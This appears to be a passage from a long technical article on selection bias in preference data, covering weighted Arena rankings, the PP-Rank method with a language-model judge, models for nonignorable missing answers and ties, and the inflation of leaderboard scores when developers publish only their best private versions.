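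Arena states that its scores "remain unbiased" however it sets the sampling probabilities, because the regression reweights the votes. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the software the company released, includes this reweighting to treat models with fewer battles fairly. The claim is reasonable for bias from the mix of pairs, but a model with few battles still gets a less precise score. Some pairs also never meet. Two unreleased models can't face each other because every battle must include a public model, and a retired model never faces its successors. The Bradley-Terry model has to infer how these pairs compare from other battles.

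Weighting the pairs also doesn't change the mix of voters and prompts. Chiang and colleagues expected their voters to be mainly hobbyists and researchers. The weights don't affect which results developers choose to publish, either.

A platform can avoid some of this weighting by picking pairs to suit the quantity it wants to estimate. *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards* (Shan, Ai and Ren, 2026) describes a method that chooses one model adaptively, then draws its opponent uniformly at random from all the others. The share of battles a model wins when it is the one chosen adaptively then estimates its average win rate against all the others. Models that the method has ruled out still serve as opponents, because removing them would change what the win rate measures.

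### Adding a language-model judge

Even with many votes, the order of the best models can be uncertain. In October 2026, the 95% range for the top model on Arena's mathematics leaderboard ran from first to 29th place. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, November 2026) proposes Prediction-Powered Ranking, or PP-Rank, which uses a language-model judge to make such rankings more precise.

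A platform has far more prompts than human votes, and a judge can cheaply predict how people would vote on them. But the judge may be biased. PP-Rank therefore uses the human votes to estimate the judge's errors, and weights them because the platform chose the pairs adaptively. It looks for the scores θ that solve

(1/N) Σᵢ Σₐ λₐ g(x̃ᵢ, a, fₐ(x̃ᵢ); θ) + (1/T) Σₜ [g(xₜ, aₜ, yₜ; θ) − λ_{aₜ} g(xₜ, aₜ, f_{aₜ}(xₜ); θ)] / πₜ(aₜ) = 0.

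The first sum runs over N extra prompts x̃ᵢ and every pair of models a, and fₐ is the judge's predicted vote for that pair. The second sum runs over the T human votes yₜ and measures how far they differ from the judge's predictions on the same prompts. The number λₐ sets how much the method relies on the judge for each pair. The judge's contributions to the two sums cancel on average, so the judge's bias does not change the target.

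Suppose the judge predicts that model A would beat model B on 70% of the extra prompts. On the prompts where people voted, A's weighted average win rate is 60% in the votes and 66% in the judge's predictions. The judge overrates A by six points, so with λ = 1 the estimate is 70 − 6 = 64%. This is higher than the 60% from the votes alone because the judge's predictions suggest that people happened to vote on prompts less favourable to A than usual.

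If the judge is uninformative, the best λ is close to zero and the method relies almost entirely on the weighted votes. Sargent and colleagues estimate λ from the data and prove that, in large samples, using the judge cannot increase the total variance of the estimated scores. A separate λ for each pair also helps when a pair comes up rarely, because the judge can shrink the errors that the pair's large weight would multiply.

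### Four assumptions about the votes

The method's confidence intervals rely on four assumptions.

1. The selection probabilities for each kind of prompt eventually settle. Guo and Xu show why this matters with LinUCB, the algorithm that could reach either of two conclusions about the same user. They gave every option a selection probability of at least 0.01, but the errors of the weighted estimate still did not follow a bell curve. With random selection, they did.
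2. Every pair always has at least some fixed minimum probability of selection.
3. Given the record and the current prompt, the choice of pair does not depend on how the person would vote.
4. No model beats another every time. This keeps the Bradley-Terry scores finite.

A platform can largely guarantee the first three through its software design. Sargent and colleagues also assume that prompts and potential votes come from a fixed distribution. That assumption would not hold if voters' tastes changed over time or if earlier comparisons influenced later votes.

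Even with a good judge, a platform that gradually stops asking people about a pair learns that pair's win rate more slowly. Sargent and colleagues prove that if human votes are partly unpredictable and a pair's selection probability fades to zero, no well-behaved estimator of its win rate can keep improving at the usual rate, in which 100 times as many votes in total make the error ten times smaller. For example, if the probability at battle t is 1/√t, the pair receives about 200 votes in the first 10,000 battles but only about 2,000 in the first million, so its error shrinks by a factor of about three rather than ten. The only exception is a judge that reproduces every individual vote.

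Letting selection probabilities shrink over time mainly reduces precision. The estimate can still improve, though more slowly, and its confidence interval can still be valid. *Inference on the Value of Policy Improvement in Adaptive Experiments* (Whitehouse, Brunskill and Syrgkanis, 2026) estimates how much a personalised policy could improve on a standard one. Its intervals remain valid in large samples as long as the selection probability at step t stays above 1/t^α for some α below one. Earlier results for evaluating a fixed policy generally required α to be no more than one-half.

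### Testing the method on simulated votes

Sargent and colleagues tested PP-Rank on about 64,000 prompts, each with responses from ten language models. Ten AI judges had already scored the responses, and the researchers averaged these scores to form one judge. A separate reward model stood in for the human voters. Its vote always went to the response it scored higher, unless the scores were close, which counted as a tie.

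Each of the main trials had 10,000 simulated votes and 30,000 extra prompts. The platform picked a pair of models at random in one-tenth of the battles and followed one of four rules in the rest. The table shows how often 90% confidence intervals contained the true difference between two models' scores, for the pair with the worst result out of 45. PPI++ is an earlier method that also combines votes with a judge but assumes that the platform doesn't choose pairs adaptively.

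| What the rule favours | Votes without weights | Weighted votes | PPI++ | PP-Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The five models with the highest scores | 40% | 88% | 0% | 88% |
| Pairs with close scores | 50% | 87% | 0% | 88% |
| Pairs whose intervals would narrow most (Arena's 2024 rule) | 88% | 88% | 86% | 87% |
| The top 30% of models (a variant of Arena's 2025 rule) | 72% | 88% | 17% | 88% |

Arena's 2024 rule picked pairs almost evenly, so the weights made little difference. They mattered much more under the variant of the 2025 rule, which favours leading models. Using the judge alone gave 0% in every row.

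PP-Rank was also more precise than the weighted votes alone. Under the first rule, it reduced the average squared error of the scores by 36% and the width of the confidence intervals by 19%. It recovered the exact ranking of all ten models in 36% of trials, compared with 29% for the weighted votes alone.

A further test measured how often the platform could correctly certify the best model. With weighted votes alone, it succeeded in 38% of trials when it picked pairs at random and in 52% when it concentrated on models that might still be the best. Adding the judge raised this to 74%. Choosing queries adaptively can therefore be worthwhile despite the drawbacks of weighting, if the queries are chosen to help answer the analyst's question.

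Some models cost much more to run than others, so a platform may want to use them less. In a second simulation, with four models priced between $0.07 and $40 per million tokens, PP-Rank used the judge to calculate how far it could lower the minimum selection probability without losing precision. This cut costs by 53% when the judge predicted the true win probability for every prompt, by 14% when its predictions were an equal mix of the true probabilities and a poor predictor's, and by almost nothing when its predictions were uninformative.

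The simulated voters were probably easier to predict than real ones. A person may vote differently on the same two responses from one day to the next, and no judge can predict that variation. The gains in precision could therefore be smaller on a real platform.

### Weighting or modelling the context

The assistant could also avoid the bias by estimating separate rates for work and leisure. In the running example, this is more precise than weighting. After 100 queries, the standard error of the overall share is about 0.054 with separate rates and 0.066 with weights divided by their sum. The weights correct for the rule's expected mix of queries, which may differ from the actual mix. Suppose 85 queries happen to fall at work and 15 in leisure, and the user answers at exactly the usual rates. The weighted share is then 0.65, while the separate rates still give 0.60.

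Modelling the context is also better if the assistant has to act on what it learns. An assistant that knows the separate rates can give short replies at work and long ones in leisure, while one that knows only a single rate of 0.60 would give short replies everywhere. Modelling the context doesn't require randomness or logged selection probabilities, as long as the assistant keeps asking questions in both contexts.

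Weighting is more useful than a model when the analyst wants an average and cannot model everything that affects the answers. Arena's visitors can type any prompt, so the analyst cannot estimate a separate win rate for each one. The analyst also may not know which features of a prompt matter, or the log may omit them, as with the terse messages. Weighting works in all of these cases if the logged probabilities are right. But it cannot correct for queries that had no chance of selection, whereas a model can at least make a prediction for them.

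Some Bayesians object to the weights in principle. Farquhar and colleagues note that David MacKay pointed out the bias from selective sampling in 1992 but dismissed it, arguing that how the data were collected should not affect the inference once the data are known. His argument agrees with the earlier derivation, but it also relies on the response model. The weights only add noise if that model is right, but they keep the estimate aimed at the target population if it is wrong.

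An analyst who is unsure about the model can use both methods, as PP-Rank does with the judge as its model. The weighted human votes correct the judge's average error even when it predicts votes badly. The estimate is precise when the judge predicts well, because the weights then multiply only small errors.

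## What can be done when the missing answers themselves decide what is missing?

An analyst who knows the probability that the program asks each question can correct for the program's choice of questions, but not for the user's failure to answer. If whether the user answers depends on what the answer would have been, the selection is nonignorable, and an analyst who doesn't model it will get the wrong result.

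Suppose the assistant asks "short or long?" on 100 occasions chosen at random. On 60 of them the user wants a short reply, usually because they are busy, and answers only half the questions. On the other 40 they want a long reply and always answer. The assistant receives 30 answers for short and 40 for long. Short makes up 30/70 = 0.43 of the answers, so the assistant concludes that the user usually prefers long replies, when in fact the user wants short ones on 0.60 of the occasions.

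### What the answers cannot reveal

Asking more often only makes the assistant more confident. The 95% interval is 0.31–0.54 after 70 answers and 0.425–0.432 after 70,000.

Let p be the true share, a the probability that the user answers when they want a short reply, and b the probability that they answer when they want a long one. The log shows how often each of three things happened:

- The user said "short": pa = 0.30.
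- The user said "long": (1 − p)b = 0.40.
- The user said nothing: the remaining 0.30.

The three frequencies add up to one, so they provide only two separate facts about three unknowns. Many explanations therefore fit perfectly.

| True share (p) | Answers when wanting short (a) | Answers when wanting long (b) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

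Every row has the same likelihood, no matter how many occasions the log covers. An analyst who ignores the missing answers is choosing the row with p = 0.43.

The data do rule out some values of p. The user said "short" on 30% of occasions, so p is at least 0.30, and said "long" on 40%, so p is at most 0.60. These bounds hold whatever the user wanted when they didn't answer, and the gap between them always equals the share of questions that went unanswered. Economists call this approach partial identification, and Charles Manski began to develop it in 1989. In this example, the true value is the upper bound because the user wanted a short reply every time they didn't answer.

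A designer can narrow the bounds by making questions easier to answer. If a one-tap version raised the user's answer rate to 90% when they want a short reply, the bounds would be 0.54 and 0.60.

Estimating the share as a single number requires outside information. If the analyst knows that the user answers half the time when they prefer short (a = 0.5) and always when they prefer long (b = 1), the 30 answers for short represent 30/0.5 = 60 occasions and the 40 for long represent 40, which recovers the share of 0.60 for short. Knowing only the ratio of a to b would be enough. The assistant could estimate that ratio by requiring an answer on a small random sample of occasions, provided the user doesn't click at random to dismiss the question.

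Knowing both rates also makes it possible to check them. With rates of 0.6 and 0.9, the answers would represent 50 and 44 occasions, for a total of 94 instead of 100. If the gap were too large to be due to chance, at least one rate would have to be wrong.

### Why an answer is missing

The table applies Mislevy and Wu's classification of missing test answers to preferences.

| Reason in a test | Counterpart in preference elicitation | Can an analyst ignore it? |
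|---|---|---|
| Alternate forms given out at random | Random queries | Yes |
| Targeted testing | Queries chosen by the user's group | Yes, if the analysis includes the group |
| Adaptive testing | Queries chosen by earlier answers | Yes, if the log holds those answers |
| Time limit | The session ends before some queries | Only if speed is unrelated to preferences |
| Omitted answer | The user sees a query and skips it | Usually not |
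| Choice of tasks | The user picks which queries to answer | Usually not |

Examiners often mark an omitted answer as wrong, on the assumption that the student didn't know it. Rose, von Davier and Xu (2010), in *Modeling Nonignorable Missing Data With Item Response Theory (IRT)*, compared this practice with treating omissions as missing and with modelling them. The choice of method can change how countries rank in international tests. A skipped question about preferences has no comparable default answer, because skipping it doesn't mean choosing either option.

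### Three ways to model the silence

**Selection models** describe what people want and then how likely they are to answer given what they want. In the example, the likelihood is

L = (pa)³⁰ × [(1 − p)b]⁴⁰ × [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)(1 − b)]³⁰.

The last factor covers the 30 silences. The analyst doesn't know which answer is missing in each case, so the factor adds the probabilities of both possibilities. The likelihood peaks at p = 0.43 if the analyst assumes that a = b, and at p = 0.60 if they assume that a is half of b. The assumed link between wanting and answering therefore identifies the model. Analysts sometimes get a single estimate without stating such a ratio, by assuming a particular curve for the probability of answering, but then the shape of the curve identifies the model.

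**Pattern-mixture models** start by separating the occasions with an answer from those without one. If s is the share of silent occasions on which the user wanted a short reply, then

p = 0.7 × 0.43 + 0.3 × s = 0.30 + 0.30s.

The log contains no information about s, so the analyst has to assume either its value or how the silent occasions relate to the answered ones. A convenient way to relate them is to multiply the odds by a factor k. The odds of wanting a short reply are 30 to 40, or 0.75, on answered occasions and 0.75k on silent ones. Setting k = 1 gives the same estimate as ignoring the silent occasions.

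This form makes it easy to run a sensitivity analysis, in which the analyst repeats the calculation over a range of assumptions.

| Odds multiplier (k) | Share wanting short when silent (s) | Overall share (p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.60 |

The analyst then looks for the value of k at which the conclusion changes. The overall share passes 0.50 when k exceeds 2.67. Whether so large a k is plausible depends on why the user skips questions, because k is also the odds of silence when the user wants a short reply divided by the odds of silence when they want a long one. Someone who knows that the user ignores pop-ups when busy could reasonably expect a large k. An analyst should choose the range of k before seeing which values favour the result they hoped for.

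**Shared-variable models** come from test theory and need several questions per person. Each person has a preference θ and a tendency to skip ξ, and the two may be correlated. Pohl and Becker (2020), in *Performance of Missing Data Approaches Under Nonignorable Missing Data Conditions*, describe the version that Holman and Glas published in 2005. One person's contribution to the likelihood is

∫∫ [∏ p(yⱼ | θ) over answered questions] × [∏ p(dⱼ | ξ) over all questions] × g(θ, ξ) dθ dξ,

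where dⱼ records whether the person skipped question j and g is the joint distribution of the two traits.

For example, suppose half of an app's users are busy people who want short replies 80% of the time and answer a quarter of the questions they get. The other half want short replies 40% of the time and answer three-quarters. The true average is 60%, but the pooled answers give 50% because busy people supply only a quarter of them. If each user gets many questions, the analyst can see that people who skip a lot tend to say "short" when they do answer, and can weight each group by its share of users.

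The model is identified because people who skip often still answer some questions. It assumes that a person is equally likely to skip a question whichever answer they would have given. The user in the first example breaks this assumption because they skip exactly when they want a short reply.

### Two causes that leave the same traces

In *Modeling nonignorable missing data processes in item calibration*, Glas and Pimentel (2006) found that adding a model of the missing answers largely solved the problem in simulated adaptive test data. Pohl and Becker tested what happens when that model is wrong. They simulated a 32-question test taken by 3,000 students whose abilities had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The table shows the bias in the estimated average ability when about 30% of answers were missing.

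| Why students omitted answers | Count as wrong | Ignore | Shared-variable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No connection with the answer | −0.74 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 45% of wrong answers and 15% of right ones | −0.38 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| 60% of wrong answers and no right ones | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| A personal tendency to omit | −0.93 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

No method worked in every case. When students omitted only wrong answers, the shared-variable model was off by almost one standard deviation, which was hardly better than ignoring the omissions.

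An analyst may not be able to tell from the data which row applies. Pohl and Becker matched the last two simulations closely and found nothing that could distinguish them. The model fitted both about equally well, and the gap between counting omissions as wrong and using the shared-variable model was about 0.93 in each. Fitting the shared-variable model did at least show that the omissions were nonignorable.

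### People who choose their own questions

A user who can pick which questions to answer may avoid the difficult ones or concentrate on subjects they care about. Pena, Costa and Oliveira (2018), in *A new item response theory model to adjust data allowing examinee choice*, give two conditions under which an analysis of test results can ignore such choices. Students must not be able to tell which questions they would get right, and students of different ability must not generally favour easier or harder ones.

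They describe an experiment by Wang, Wainer and Thissen that tested the first condition by asking 225 students which question in each pair they would rather answer, then making them answer both. In one pair, 20% of students preferred the much harder question. They did far better on the question they had rejected, and the students who preferred the easier question outscored them on both. An analyst who saw only the answers to the preferred questions would have missed this.

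The same design could work for preferences. On a random sample of occasions, an app could ask which of two questions the user would rather answer, then ask both.

Modelling the choices directly soon becomes impractical. One earlier model has separate parameters for every set of questions a student might choose. Pena and colleagues calculate that this model would need more than 900 trillion students if each picked 20 questions out of 50. They instead use a summary of which questions students tend to choose together as evidence of how hard each question is. In simulations where choices were not random, this method estimated difficulty much better than the standard model did.

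### Ties and "cannot decide"

Analysts often turn ties into missing answers, even though a tie is itself an answer. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) notes that human preference datasets seldom let annotators say they are indifferent. Developers may discard the ties that do occur. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) compared 3,600 pairs of responses using fixed rules and kept only the 1,220 that had a winner.

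How this affects the scores depends on why people declare ties. In Rao and Kupper's 1967 model, the one with an "about equal" answer described earlier, people declare a tie when they cannot perceive a large enough difference. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) describes Davidson's 1970 model instead as a gate, where people either reach a decision or don't, and if they do, they choose according to the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) likewise notes that Davidson's model preserves the Bradley-Terry ratio between the two options' chances of winning, while Rao and Kupper's does not.

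Suppose option A truly leads B by two points, and people declare a tie 46% of the time when two options are equally good. The table shows the lead that an ordinary Bradley-Terry model would estimate.

| How ties arise | Ties at a two-point lead | Estimate if people must choose and pick at random | Estimate if the analyst discards ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rao and Kupper | 22% | 1.67 | 2.74 |
| Davidson | 36% | 1.07 | 2.00 |

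Discarding ties is harmless under Davidson's model but exaggerates the preferred option's lead under Rao and Kupper's. Forcing a choice understates the lead under both models. Ties, unlike unanswered questions, provide evidence about their cause, because an analyst who keeps them can check how quickly they become rarer as the gap between options grows.

Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, derive the general formula for the bias from forced choices under Rao and Kupper's model and subtract that bias during training. They also find that a model that allows ties gives better results than the ordinary one, although language models rather than people labelled the ties.

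Ties on real platforms may fit neither model. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied three sets of votes from Chatbot Arena, in which 30–40% of battles were draws. Draws were about 1.37 times as likely for prompts that GPT-4.1 had rated very easy, and 1.35 times as likely for highly objective ones. The gap between the two competitors' ratings had almost no effect on the chance of a draw. Rating systems that ignored draws predicted later results slightly better, with average relative gains of 0.5–3%. But discarding draws removes a disproportionate number of easy and objective prompts, so the remaining votes no longer represent what people ask.

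People may also have different reasons for not picking a winner. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) reports that 18.7% of arena votes were ties and another 17.0% were "both are bad", which it interprets to mean that neither response met the voter's standard. If a designer offers only one button for "about equal", "both are bad" and "I can't tell", the analyst cannot separate these reasons later.

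### When the selection rule is code

An analyst rarely knows what makes a person leave a question unanswered, but can read the rule a program uses to choose its questions. If the program used information that isn't in the log, the analyst can calculate the selection factor and keep it in the likelihood. The program's choice of question then counts as evidence about the user.

Suppose an assistant reads each user's old chats and guesses whether they prefer short replies. The guess is right for 90% of users, whichever style they prefer. The assistant asks 80% of the users it thinks prefer short replies and 20% of the rest, but it doesn't log the guess. A user who prefers short replies gets the question with probability

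0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74,

and a user who prefers long ones gets it with probability 0.26. If half of all users prefer short replies, a user who receives the question has a 0.74 chance of preferring them even before answering. For a user who doesn't receive it, the chance is 0.26.

An assistant asks 500 of its 1,000 users whether they prefer short or long replies, and 370 say "short" while 130 say "long". Users who prefer short replies had a 0.74 probability of being asked, and users who prefer long replies had a 0.26 probability. The analyst divides each count by the matching probability, getting 370/0.74 = 500 and 130/0.26 = 500, and correctly concludes that half of the users prefer short replies.

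The code gives the 80% and 20% figures but not the accuracy of the guess. Without the accuracy, exactly two explanations fit the counts. Either the guess is right 90% of the time and half of users prefer short replies, or the guess is no better than chance and 74% prefer them. Knowing the rule has reduced a range of possibilities to these two, and running the guessing program on some users with known preferences would show which is correct.

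*Modeling Not-Reached Items in Timed Tests* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2022) similarly uses a known rule, the test's time limit. For a student who runs out of time, it multiplies the usual likelihood by the probability that the next question would have taken longer than the time left. Because the examiners set the limit, this requires a model of how fast students work but no further assumption about why answers are missing. An assistant that withdraws its question after ten seconds could use its users' response times in the same way. The method assumes a fixed limit, so it would fail if the assistant gave less time to users who seemed impatient and didn't record why.

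Often the program's choice of questions and the user's silence both affect which answers are missing. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Recommendations with Missing-Not-At-Random Rewards* (Takahashi, Maru and Shoji, 2025) corrects for both by dividing each observation by the probability that the program asked and the probability that the user answered. If those probabilities were 0.2 and 0.5, the answer would count ten times. In a simulation with 1,000 records, using the true probabilities removed the bias but made the estimate very unstable. Rougher probabilities, averaged over users for each position on the screen, worked better. When position mattered most, they reduced the average squared error by 88% compared with correcting only for the program's choice. But the simulation assumed that the chance of observing a response depended on the user's recorded context and the position, not on the response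 itself, so the method wouldn't help with a user who stays silent because of what they want.

### Copied replies and self-chosen songs

Developers can also learn from what users do without being asked, such as copying a reply. A user who copies a reply probably liked it, but one who doesn't may have been just as satisfied.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, built a selection model for this problem. They divide cases into four groups according to whether the user is satisfied and whether they are inclined to act. Only satisfied users who are inclined to act copy the reply. If s is the probability of satisfaction and t the probability of being inclined to act, the probability that the user liked a reply they did not copy is

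s(1 − t) / (1 − st).

With s = 0.8 and t = 0.25, this is 0.75, so treating the reply as disliked would usually be wrong. During training, the method alternates between estimating these group probabilities and updating its models of s and t.

They tested the method on three datasets with explicit ratings. They hid these ratings and replaced them with simulated copying. The table shows R², the share of variation in the true ratings that each reward model explained.

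| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat every uncopied reply as disliked | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Best of the other methods | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| Four-group model | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

The researchers' method had its largest advantage over the simplest method when users rarely acted. On UltraFeedback, the gap in R² was about 0.65 when 10% of satisfied users copied the reply and 0.10 when 90% did. The researchers also used the reward models to train a 7-billion-parameter language model for safety. It scored 0.84 on the HarmBench test with the simplest method, 0.91 with the best alternative and 0.93 with theirs.

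These are good results, but they don't solve the identification problem. The log records only how often users copy a reply, which is the share of users it satisfies multiplied by the share of satisfied users who copy it. If 20% of users copy a reply, it could have satisfied 80% of them, with 25% of those copying it, or satisfied 25%, with 80% of those copying it. The proof that the method is unbiased assumes that the group probabilities are already correct. Separating the two shares requires something besides the counts, such as the structure of the networks, and simulated copying cannot show whether that would separate them correctly for real users.

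In *A First Look at Selection Bias in Preference Elicitation for Recommendation*, Gupta, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2023) studied systems that ask users about topics before recommending items. They found no public dataset of such conversations, so they simulated one from Yahoo's music ratings, which cover 15,400 users and 1,000 songs. The training ratings were for songs that users had chosen to rate, while the test ratings were for songs picked at random. The researchers grouped the songs into artificial topics and averaged the ratings within each.

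With 50 topics, a standard prediction method had an average squared error of 2.59. Inverse probability weighting cut this to 1.08. Ranking quality barely changed, from 0.748 to 0.755 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

Another test used artificial ratings in which users were more likely to reveal topics they liked. Weighting reduced the squared error from 1.40 to 0.81 when this bias was strongest, but only from 1.08 to 0.99 when it was weakest, where it also made the rankings slightly worse. A method that instead modelled which topics users had been exposed to raised the error to about 3.9 when the bias was weakest. A correction based on a wrong explanation of why ratings are missing can therefore be worse than no correction.

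### Scores that nobody publishes

Answers can also go missing after people have given them. If a developer tests several versions of a language model and publishes only the best score, the low scores are missing because they are low.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Chatbot Arena let developers do this. They identified 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4's release, and ten from Google between January and March 2025. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which submits models to the leaderboard.

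The highest of several noisy scores is too high on average, even if the models are identical. If one score has density f and cumulative probability F, the best of N independent scores has density

N f(x) F(x)^(N−1).

Picking the best-scoring of several model versions can be described by a selection model, and knowing the number of versions is enough to identify it. If the errors are normally distributed, the best of two identical models scores 0.56 standard errors too high on average. The average excess rises to 1.5 standard errors for the best of ten and about 2.0 for the best of 27.

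Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. LMArena replied that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is statistical noise. That is correct, but a developer who publishes only the higher score exploits that noise.

The two sides also disagreed about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated it and reported a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in their summary, but about 50 points from 20 in the main text. LMArena objected that such figures depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions vary. It calculated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive.

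A rough calculation supports LMArena's figure for identical models. On Arena's scale, 400 points correspond to odds of ten to one, so 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents give a standard error of about 6 points. The highest-scoring of 50 identical models should score about 14 points too high. If the early votes still count, 3,000 new ones would halve this overestimate.

New votes do not remove the advantage of picking a version that voters really prefer. Singh and colleagues also submitted two different versions of a larger Cohere model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, and some of that gap may be real. LMArena considers it good for testing to help developers find their best model. But a developer that can try 27 versions still has an advantage over one that tries a single version, even if every published score is accurate. LMArena says any developer may test as many versions as its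 capacity allows.

Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish every score and limit the number of private versions, suggesting a maximum of three at a time. LMArena instead promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions of a model in parallel, it would label the model's score "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 new votes. If the earlier 3,000 votes still counted, an initial error of 11 points would have shrunk to about 7 by the time LMArena removed the label.
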